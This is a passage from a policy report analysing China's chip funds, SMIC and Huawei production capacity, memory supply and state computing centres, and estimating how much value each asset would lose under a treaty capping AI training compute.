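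Companies are also setting up smaller funds. In June 2026 a group of Chinese chip firms launched a private fund of 3.91 billion yuan (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). A month later the state insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*).

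### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines

Lithography machines project a pattern of light onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, out of China. These machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light.

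With one exposure, a DUV machine cannot print lines as close together as a 7-nanometre chip needs. SMIC therefore uses multi-patterning, which splits a dense layer's pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another, so that the lines of each fall in the gaps left by the others. SMIC now exposes some layers up to four times, according to *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, an article on the German technology news site heise.

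The results are better than many observers expected. In December 2025 the chip-analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and confirmed in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that SMIC had made it with N+3, a denser version of its 7-nanometre-class process. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. N+3 is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

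The extra exposures slow SMIC's production and spoil more of its chips. Each one occupies a machine and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous ones. The DUV machines ASML may sell to China align to within about 1.5 nanometres, while its best ones manage less than 1, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Small errors accumulate, and Tom's Hardware warns that once they pass a certain point in the wiring layers, the share of good chips can collapse. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

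Large dies suffer most, and Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If fatal defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of dies without any is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 percent of the dies work for a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. That implies one fatal defect for every 380 square millimetres or so. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, ignoring the partial dies lost at the edge.

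| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% (assumed) | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Near the largest printable die | 800 | 12% | 11 |

The smaller dies Huawei uses in the 950 more than triple the number of good dies per wafer. Even so, an Ascend die uses almost six times as much wafer as a phone processor, so a foundry seeking only profit would make phone chips first. The actual yield is secret, and a better process would narrow these differences.

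### Two counts of China's advanced capacity

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can make differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Chinese output at 7 nanometres and finer was under 20,000 wafers in early 2026. This figure is presumably monthly, since Tom's Hardware gives the accompanying target as a monthly rate. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, an estimate they called conservative.

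Part of the gap probably arises because Nikkei's figure is for output and the SemiAnalysis figure is for capacity. Output lags well behind capacity in a foundry that is expanding quickly and takes most of a year to finish a chip. Wafers that came out in February 2026 went in around the middle of 2025, when SMIC had fewer machines.

The two sources may also define "advanced" differently. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all Chinese production at 22 nanometres and finer. If SMIC alone had 45,000 at 7 nanometres, China would have had almost no production between 22 and 7. It seems more likely that the SemiAnalysis figure includes some lines that were not yet making 7-nanometre chips. Neither source publishes enough detail to settle this, so 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month is a reasonable range for the start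 of 2026.

The forecasts differ less than the estimates of starting capacity. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei's sources describe a national goal of 100,000 within one to two years, and some also report a goal of another 500,000 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be at least eleven times the capacity of early 2026, and American controls on chipmaking tools make it doubtful. Because it is a reported goal with no published budget, an assessment of what China would lose under a treaty should treat it as a forgone gain and discount it heavily.

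SMIC will not supply all of this. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, long specialised in older processes but can now make 7-nanometre chips, reportedly with Huawei's help. It expects to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the Chinese accelerator designer Biren plans to use the line. Huawei is also adding its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent almost nothing on chipmaking tools in 2022, $7.3 billion in 2024 and over $9 billion by September 2025, partly to equip its factories and partly to copy the tools. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei set up, raised $2.8 billion.

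### How much of the advanced capacity goes to Ascend chips

The yield figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of this capacity AI chips would use. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million 950-series chips in 2026. Each needs two good dies, and Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that packaging succeeds 80 percent of the time. At 62 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 3,600 wafers a month for these chips. Huawei will also make about 430,000 of the older 910C. Those would take about 4,800 more wafers a month if SMIC supplied all the dies, though Huawei may still have some from TSMC.

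Ascend production would therefore take between 3,600 and 8,400 wafers a month. That is 18 to 42 percent of Nikkei's 20,000, but 6 to 14 percent of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. Accelerators from Cambricon and other Chinese designers would add to the share. The unresolved dispute over capacity matters for premise 2 because AI orders are a large part of the advanced lines' business if Nikkei is right, but a small part if SemiAnalysis is.

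SMIC could fill some of the gap with phone chips. Oppo and Xiaomi, two large Chinese phone makers, have their own processors made at TSMC, and Beijing could press them to move production to SMIC. They would get a worse chip at a higher price, so SMIC would earn less from these orders than the capacity of its lines suggests.

### SMIC's spending and its ordinary business

SMIC planned to spend about $8.1 billion (about 55 billion yuan) on new plant and equipment in 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), after revenue of $9.33 billion in 2025. Phase III of the Big Fund would average 34 billion yuan a year for the whole industry if it were paid out evenly over ten years. By this measure, SMIC may be the largest investor in Chinese chipmaking today, reinvesting revenue from its customers, although state shareholders own much of the company.

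The state has helped mostly by providing capital, and direct grants look small by comparison. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) lists only $20 million of government funding among the company's one-off gains in the first half of 2026, less than half a percent of revenue.

凤凰网 reports that SMIC's capital spending fell from $1.836 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.094 billion in the third. SMIC also paid $1.306 billion into unnamed affiliated companies in the third quarter, so some of its expansion may be happening outside its own accounts. It recorded $1.270 billion of depreciation and amortisation that quarter. At that rate, its existing assets lose about $5 billion of book value a year, with or without a treaty. If a cap came two years later, today's plant would be worth about $10 billion less on SMIC's books.

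SMIC does not publish its revenue by process node, so outsiders don't know exactly how much comes from mature chips, those made at 28 nanometres and above. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) calls that range the core of SMIC's and Hua Hong's business. In the third quarter, older 8-inch wafers, which are used for mature chips, brought in 21.1 percent of SMIC's wafer revenue. The other 78.9 percent came from 12-inch wafers, which SMIC uses for both mature and advanced chips.

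SMIC's average revenue was about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, or about $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. SMIC does not disclose a price for advanced wafers, so this estimate assumes they sell for four times the average, or about $9,100. At that price, 20,000 advanced wafers a month would account for roughly 18 percent of wafer revenue, and 45,000 would account for roughly 40 percent. Mature chips would bring in the remaining 60 to 82 percent. Nikkei's figure of 20,000 covers all of China, so SMIC's advanced share could be below 18 percent.

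The breakdown by customer is consistent with this. SMIC divides its wafer revenue among consumer electronics (40.6 percent), industry and cars (19.3), computers and tablets (18.3), smartphones (14.3) and connected and wearable devices (7.5). It has no category for data centres, so revenue from the AI accelerators it makes must be counted in one of these.

AI helps SMIC's mature lines, because data centres need many simple chips to manage power and memory. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, credited such chips with pushing third-quarter revenue above the company's forecast. If a cap slowed the building of data centres, the older factories would therefore lose some orders, but they would probably find others. SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter and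 Hua Hong's ran at nearly 103 percent in the second, and factories this full have customers waiting, at least while the current boom lasts.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly the older 910B. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025.

Much of that output used foreign parts. Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of American export controls. Chinese buyers also acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the December 2024 announcement of the American ban and its enforcement. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies alongside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 2025 sales figures therefore reflect Huawei's stockpiling more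 than what Chinese factories could make.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the supply of foreign memory to run out and Huawei's output to fall to roughly 300,000 units in 2026. Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 million, five times as high. The two broadly agree about Chinese HBM. Their figures differ mainly because Huawei was able to build the 950PR without HBM and because Epoch AI thinks more of the stockpile of foreign memory was left in 2026.

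| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 128 GB, slower type | Probably CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB of HBM | Samsung stacks, mostly from the 2024 stockpile |
| 950DT | 240,000 | 96 GB of HBM | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| 950DT | 80,000 | 96 GB of HBM | Smuggled |

By number of chips, 34 percent of the 2026 output relies on foreign memory. By computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, the share is about 43 percent, because the 910C is the more powerful chip. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but the 910C figure rests mostly on a stockpile whose size is better known. That stockpile should be gone by the end of 2026, so a treaty signed in 2027 or later would come too late to strand that part of Huawei's business.

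Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders for the 950PR, the chip without HBM, and its price has reportedly risen by about 20 percent. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the demand to DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend chips and runs it on them. The orders are mainly for inference, which MIRI's draft would leave legal.

Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Across 1.5 million chips, that averages $8,000 each, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. Both figures can be right, because most of the units are the simpler 950PR and Huawei may deliver some of the year's chips in 2027. But valuing China's installed accelerators at $20,000 each would probably overstate their cost.

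### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027, the 970 in late 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030, according to its published roadmap. The 960 and 970 should each double the performance of the chip before it.

SMIC's manufacturing will contribute little to the doubling. The 960 will use the same N+3 process as the 950, and the 970 will probably use the next one, which packs transistors only about 20 percent more densely. Huawei will have to get the rest from larger dies and more dies per package. Epoch AI therefore describes the plan as largely a packaging roadmap, and the packaging and stacking firms in Phase III's portfolio suit that plan well.

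The 990 would be the first Ascend to use a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two or more logic dies and bonds them face to face. This fits more transistors above each square millimetre without printing finer features. Huawei is trying it first on phone processors, and reports that the folded Kirin chip of 2026 has 54 percent more transistors for its footprint and uses 41 percent less power. Folding an AI chip is much harder because its dies are larger and both dies in a stack have to work. Epoch AI estimates that at the defect rate used above, about half of stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies.

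A limit on training runs would leave this roadmap legal. A ban on research into better AI chips, such as the one in Article VIII of MIRI's draft, could stop much of it, though the phone version might survive if inspectors accepted that it was for phones. Huawei has built none of these later chips, so China would be losing almost entirely future gains. Beijing could still mind this loss more than any other, because the roadmap is China's way around the lithography ban.

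### CXMT and the shortage of memory

CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and HBM consists of stacked DRAM dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated CXMT's capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers a month and expected it to reach 300,000 by the end of that year. Analysts cited by Epoch AI expect capacity to triple by 2030.

CXMT has put very little of its wafer capacity into HBM so far. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT put 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. The share of its wafers going to HBM would climb from 9 percent in 2026 to more than 30 percent by 2030. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of foreign tools in 2024, when it expected American restrictions. To turn a DRAM line into an HBM line, it must add machines that drill vertical connections through the dies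 and others that stack them, and some of those machines are under export controls.

Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba scale up their own chips. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, not much more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026 with foreign memory included.

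HBM lines have few customers outside AI, but CXMT could probably switch the DRAM wafer production behind HBM back to ordinary memory, which is scarce. SMIC's interim report for 2026 says that memory makers' shift towards AI squeezed the supply for phones and personal computers and pushed up costs. If a cap reduced demand for HBM, CXMT would lose the use of its stacking equipment and the higher price of the finished product, but it could still use most of the factory. Ordinary memory would be a weaker fallback if the cap also cut AI demand everywhere, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would switch back to it too and drive its price down.

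The state's stake in CXMT is less clear. Patel and colleagues write that Phase III of the Big Fund put $2 billion into the company, while TrendForce lists the CXMT holding under Phase II. If Patel and colleagues are right, that investment is many times larger than all the Phase III deals with published prices.

### Spent, committed and announced

Adding the rows below together would count some money twice, because Big Fund money also appears in the spending of the companies the fund invests in. Spending on computing centres is separate. "Committed" means an investor has signed or registered a promise to pay, and "announced" means it has only stated a plan.

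| Amount | Who pays | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138.7 billion yuan | Big Fund Phase I | From 2014 | Spent, with part now held as SMIC shares |
| 204.1 billion yuan | Big Fund Phase II | From 2019 | Spent at least in large part |
| 344 billion yuan | 19 shareholders of Big Fund Phase III | Registered May 2024 | Committed, with at least one bank allowed until 2034 to pay |
| 160 billion yuan, within the 344 billion | Big Fund Phase III | 2025 | Committed, with 0.75 billion in deals of known price |
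| Over $9 billion | Huawei, for chipmaking tools | By September 2025 | Spent |
| $2.8 billion | Investors in SiCarrier | By September 2025 | Raised, and being spent |
| $2.9 billion | SMIC, for plant and equipment | April to September 2026 | Spent |
| $2.3 billion | SMIC, into affiliated companies | April to September 2026 | Spent by SMIC, with the final use unknown |
| About $8.1 billion, including the $2.9 billion | SMIC, for plant and equipment | All of 2026 | Announced for the year, partly spent |
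| 3.91 billion yuan | Private fund of chip companies | June 2026 | Committed |
| 4.999 billion yuan | China Life | July 2026 | Announced |
| No published budget | Chinese foundries, for 500,000 more advanced wafers a month | By 2030 | Reported as a goal |

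## State-backed computing centres

Many of the chips described above go into computing centres that the Chinese state has planned, subsidised or partly paid for. Some of these centres were largely unused in 2025, so a cap on training could not have reduced their value much. By 2026, however, Chinese AI companies were short of computing power, and much of the seemingly surplus capacity had customers again.

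### Eastern Data, Western Computing

In February 2022 Beijing launched the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme (东数西算). Eastern cities produce most of the country's data, while the west and north have cheap wind and solar power, spare land and cool air. The programme puts data centres near the power and connects them to the coast by fibre. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, compares the programme with earlier projects that moved water, electricity and gas across China.

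Planners expected energy-intensive work that can wait, such as training AI models, to go west, and work that needs an instant answer to stay in the east. A limit on training would therefore restrict work they intended for the western centres.

The programme has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Four hubs are around the big population centres of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the others are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Counts of China's computing centres vary by definition. In 2023 the country had 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres", the Chinese term for AI data centres. By June 2025 the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres of all kinds, according to a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail.

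Official figures put China's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in June 2025, according to *2025中国算力大会* (环球网, 2025), and at 2,185 EFLOPS a year later, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026). The second figure counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 does about 990 trillion a second, so it equals roughly 2.2 million H100s. It is a theoretical maximum for all the AI chips in the country, including private and idle ones.

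After four years of the programme, the east still had 55.9 percent of China's AI computing capacity and the west had 32.6 percent, according to 凤凰网's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026).

Cheap western power also saves less than the programme's logic suggests. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an Australian commentary, gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 in parts of the east. Based on figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, an Nvidia system of 72 chips costs about $2.6 million and draws about 150 kilowatts. Running all year, it would use 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, so western power would save about 315,000 yuan, or $47,000. The purchase price, spread over five years, is $520,000 a year, so leaving the chips idle for an extra 9 percent of the time would cancel the saving. Cheaper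 cooling would change that figure a little, but having enough customers to keep the chips busy matters far more than the price of electricity.

### Who pays

Nobody has published a complete account of the cost. The head of China's National Data Administration said direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024 and had drawn in more than 200 billion in total. Hanso lists the three state telecom companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) among the largest investors, along with Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. State banks, Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in the hubs.

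Reuters added up figures in government procurement documents and found 2.4 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in the first part of 2025. Most of the 2025 money went to Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs.

Private investment now looks larger than state investment, at least in Inner Mongolia, the most successful region. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that about 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026, with combined investment of over 200 billion yuan. The state still owns many of the buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis survey of more than 1,000 sites, estimates that the state telecom companies own a third of national data-centre capacity. ByteDance occupies about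 a fifth of national capacity and rents nearly all of it.

This mixture makes "state-backed" a loose label. If a cap reduced the rent a centre could charge, the loss might be split among a provincial government, a state telecom company and a private tenant with a long lease.

### The glut of 2024 and 2025

Developers announced over 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot's summary of an MIT Technology Review investigation. Many then struggled to find customers. In July 2025 four sources told Reuters that the centres were using around 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Local governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

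The 20 to 30 percent figure and an official target of 60 percent may not measure the same thing, though commentators often compare them, as The Strategist does. Hanso traces the target to a 2021 government plan, in which it applied to 上架率, the share of space in server racks that has equipment in it. The Reuters story does not define its figure, which could refer to racks or to how heavily the chips were used.

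The difference is large, because

share of potential computing in use = share of racks filled × share of the time that the installed machines are busy

A Beijing industry association found 34 to 41 percent of racks filled in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, in Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. That is well short of the target, which also counts filled racks. The lower figure from Reuters is compatible with the association's, because installed servers can be idle part of the time. If 40 percent of a centre's racks hold servers, and those servers are busy half the time, the centre uses 20 percent of its potential.

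The evidence for the most dramatic figure is weaker. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats a claim that up to 80 percent of new capacity was unused. The claim comes from MIT Technology Review, which attributed it to local sources. The Wccftech version mentioned earlier changes "up to" to "more than" and applies the figure to all of China's AI computing, not just new capacity. No published data supports that version.

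The official rack occupancy rate for June 2026 was 71.4 percent. People's Daily Online's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) translates it as a "utilization rate", but the Chinese reports use 上架率, the share of racks that are occupied. The figure is a national average for computing facilities of every kind, so clusters in Gansu could still be half empty. It also doesn't measure how much the installed chips are used, so full racks could hold idle chips.

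### Why so many centres had few customers

Distance was one cause of the shortage of customers, because it delays data. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and real lines are slower and less direct. Data from Qingyang, for example, travels west to Lanzhou before turning back east. The programme aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but many remote centres missed this target. Delay is a serious problem for financial trading, but someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice another 30 milliseconds. Delay therefore explains the shortage of ordinary customers better than the shortage of AI customers.

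The price of the connection probably did more harm to AI work. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit a second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, and could make up 75 percent of the cost of some computing tasks. An industry figure told 中国证券报 (2026), a financial newspaper, that lines that might once have cost over a million yuan a year now cost 200,000 to 300,000.

Incompatible chips made the spare capacity harder to sell. Many centres mix Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips, each with its own software. A customer who needs 5,000 identical chips can't use 1,000 each of five kinds. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a think tank attached to the industry ministry, says that a company moving a model from one kind to another can face heavy costs to rewrite its code.

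Local officials had reasons to build anyway. A data centre raises a province's recorded investment and may impress superiors, regardless of who uses it. Provinces offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Shaanxi, which has no hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments built without regard to demand because they expected government bodies and state firms to buy the computing power. Zhongwei has since changed its rules to reward builders only once they have found clients and installed equipment.

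The market also changed while the centres were under construction. Many developers had planned to rent chips to companies training their own models. According to TechSpot, DeepSeek's models, released in early 2025, helped unsettle that business. A company that can download a good model for free has less reason to train one. Some owners had therefore lost expected income from training well before any government considered a treaty to limit training.

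### Beijing's response

Xi Jinping publicly criticised the duplication at a high-level party meeting in July 2025, asking whether every province had to develop industries in artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He also warned against officials who invest recklessly and move on before the debts appear.

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) had already asked for closer review of new projects in areas where less than half the rack space was full. In 2025 the state planning agency began a national assessment and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A source told Reuters that the agency also intended to require new projects to have a signed buyer and a minimum level of use. Large projects now need national approval, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western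 AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026), a summary of a television report.

The industry ministry and the three telecom companies planned a national network to pool spare computing power from existing centres and sell it as a cloud service. A customer would specify an amount of computing, and the network would supply it from whatever chips were free at any centre. The target is to have standard connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

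China has made faster progress in counting its computing capacity than in selling it. Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that a single database, updated in real time, covered 70 percent of the country's computing resources. He called this the first of three stages. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the national trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could assign work to 110,000 petaflops of capacity. That is equivalent to at most about 7 percent of the country's AI capacity at the end of 2025, which was 1.59 million petaflops. In October 2026 People's Daily still described several constraints on moving work between regions.

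Xi's criticism did not stop local governments from building. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Shatian, a town in Guangdong, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park in July 2026. That is half of what the whole programme had reportedly attracted by mid-2024.

### The shortage of 2026

By April 2026 the problem had reversed. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes major Chinese model developers and cloud companies slowing their services, limiting access and raising prices because they could not get enough chips. Much of the new demand came from coding assistants and AI agents, programs that call a model many times to complete a long task.

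China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. Tencent was already short of processors in 2025. It spent 79.2 billion yuan on equipment and buildings that year, less than it intended, and its president said it had long been unable to buy the processors it wanted.

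*NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (TrendForce, 2026) cites industry estimates that H100 rents had risen 20 to 30 percent since October 2025. Alibaba's cloud business raised prices for AI computing by 5 to 34 percent. A system of Nvidia H200 chips, bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use. Scarcity had raised its value more than age had lowered it, so a cap signed in mid-2026 could have destroyed more of the system's value than one signed when the owner bought it.

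Everlyn and colleagues found high vacancy in Chinese data centres alongside the chip shortage. Both findings can be right, because the vacancy is a surplus of buildings, while the AI companies were short of chips. Export controls and scarce high-bandwidth memory limited the chip supply, so empty data centres in places such as Gansu didn't help companies that couldn't buy accelerators.

Many of the empty halls are also unsuited to the chips. Chinese developers mostly built for "retail" customers, who rent a few racks each. The industry ministry's standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts. The Nvidia system described above draws as much power as 60 standard racks, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, at nearly 600 kilowatts, draws as much as 240. An owner would need new power supplies and usually liquid cooling before installing such machines.

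Underused centres often had unsuitable chips. TechSpot described a surplus of computing power in central and western China alongside a shortage of chips that met current needs. A small centre with older or mixed hardware cannot serve the largest models.

Timing also explains some of the contrast. The most quoted figures for idle capacity date from the first seven months of 2025, before much of the growth in demand. Using them to describe the centres in late 2026 would understate how much the owners could now lose.

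### Support for domestic chips

In November 2025 China began to offer electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent to data centres that used Chinese-made chips, according to The Strategist. The subsidies seem intended to offset the extra electricity cost of running those chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much power as the Nvidia system. It also does more work, so the gap per operation is smaller, but a large discount would still cover much of the extra cost. The Strategist reads the subsidies as further evidence of weak demand, but the shortage a few months later counts against that.

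Local support for computing power has continued in 2026. 张 and 徐 (2026) describe computing subsidies and electricity rewards in Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, which also has a 2 billion yuan industrial fund. They do not say that these benefits depend on using Chinese chips. It is uncertain whether the 50 percent discounts of 2025 still apply.

The rule on foreign chips is stricter, but its terms are less public. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The report was not based on a published rule, and it is unclear how strictly officials enforce the ban a year later. The active rental market for H100s in April 2026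 shows that Nvidia chips remained in use elsewhere.

Domestic chips are also being used in larger clusters. In July 2026 the state planning agency announced that the first AI cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips had entered service, according to 千龙网's *截至6月底全国智能算力规模达到去年同期2.8倍* (2026). A training limit would affect such a cluster far more than a centre that rents out a few hundred chips for inference.

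If the ban holds, state-funded centres will buy Huawei's chips even where Nvidia's would earn more. Part of the centres' weak returns will then be due to Beijing's procurement policy rather than a treaty.

### "Computing power" in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030 and is accompanied by more detailed plans for each sector. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Damien Ma (2026) compares the new energy plan, released in June 2026, with the previous one. The old plan discussed building "data centres" (数据中心). The new one drops that term and refers repeatedly to "computing power" (算力), which it treats as a source of electricity demand that planners should connect directly to wind and solar farms.

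Ma concludes that Beijing wants computing centres to absorb surplus renewable power. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grid operators turn away a lot of wind and solar output. Computing centres in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and will use an estimated 9 billion in 2026. Computing centres could still serve this purpose under a limit on training runs, because chips also draw power for inference, but not under a treaty that switched the chips off.

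The plan for the information and communications sector, released in August 2026, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, about four and a half times the June 2026 level. It also calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 processors, which People's Daily links to the growing needs of training. Most of this capacity does not exist yet, so China would forgo a gain if a cap prevented it.

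### Centres that had lost value without a cap

The clearest losses are the cancelled projects. No treaty could reduce the value of a centre that will never open.

Limits on AI training would hardly affect the income that remote centres with empty racks earn from leasing space and storing data. In Zhongwei, according to a local manager, the data centre's main business in 2025 was still leasing racks, and many western centres stored data instead of processing it. The Strategist reports that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centres despite large subsidies. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) reports that the province was still building data centres in August 2026 and had high local debt. Creditors there may face losses whether or not China signs a compute cap agreement.

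Centres that bought chips in 2023 and 2024 to rent out for training lost many of their intended customers in early 2025. Those with Nvidia's H-series chips have probably recovered, because rents and resale prices have risen. Those with older or mixed hardware are less likely to have recovered, although the shortage may have brought them some inference work.

The centres that kept or gained value are mostly large, well connected and leased to big technology companies. Ulanqab has a network delay to Beijing of no more than 5 milliseconds, counts Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei among its tenants, and had 22 computing projects under construction in its high-tech zone in autumn 2026. Inner Mongolia's total capacity had reached 363,000 petaflops by August, nearly quadrupling in less than two years. Most of the value that computing centres could lose under a cap is in places like these.

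Outsiders cannot add up the two groups because no public source gives earnings or chip use for each centre. China's National Data Administration, however, uses Gao's database, which shows the operating status of individual centres. In any negotiation, Beijing would therefore know far better than Washington how much of China's claimed loss had already happened.

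## How much value each kind of asset would lose

China's spending has paid for assets ranging from phone-chip factories to clusters of thousands of AI chips, and a treaty would affect them very differently. The table rates how much of its remaining value each asset would lose under each of five measures a treaty might contain. "Low" means under 10 percent, "medium" 10 to 40 percent and "high" more than 40 percent. "Gain" means the measure would make the asset scarcer and so more valuable. The ratings are judgements, and they assume MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and no restriction on inference.

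| Asset | Training limit | Registration and monitoring | Production quota | Chip research ban | Halt or destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed accelerators | Medium | Low | Gain | Gain | Gain from a halt, total loss from destruction |
| Large linked clusters | Medium | Low, or high if inspectors slow the links | Gain | Gain | Gain from a halt, total loss from destruction |
| Advanced fabs | Low | Low | Low to medium | Low | Medium |
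| High-bandwidth memory lines | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Equipment and research holdings | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Computing centres (buildings and power) | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium from a halt, high from destruction |
| Mature-node fabs | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

### What Chinese accelerators do now

A training limit costs a chip's owner only what the chip would have earned from training above the limit. So far, such training has been a small part of Chinese chips' work. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that domestic computing power had previously gone mainly to inference (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). Half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs, which Tom's Hardware calls primarily inference chips.

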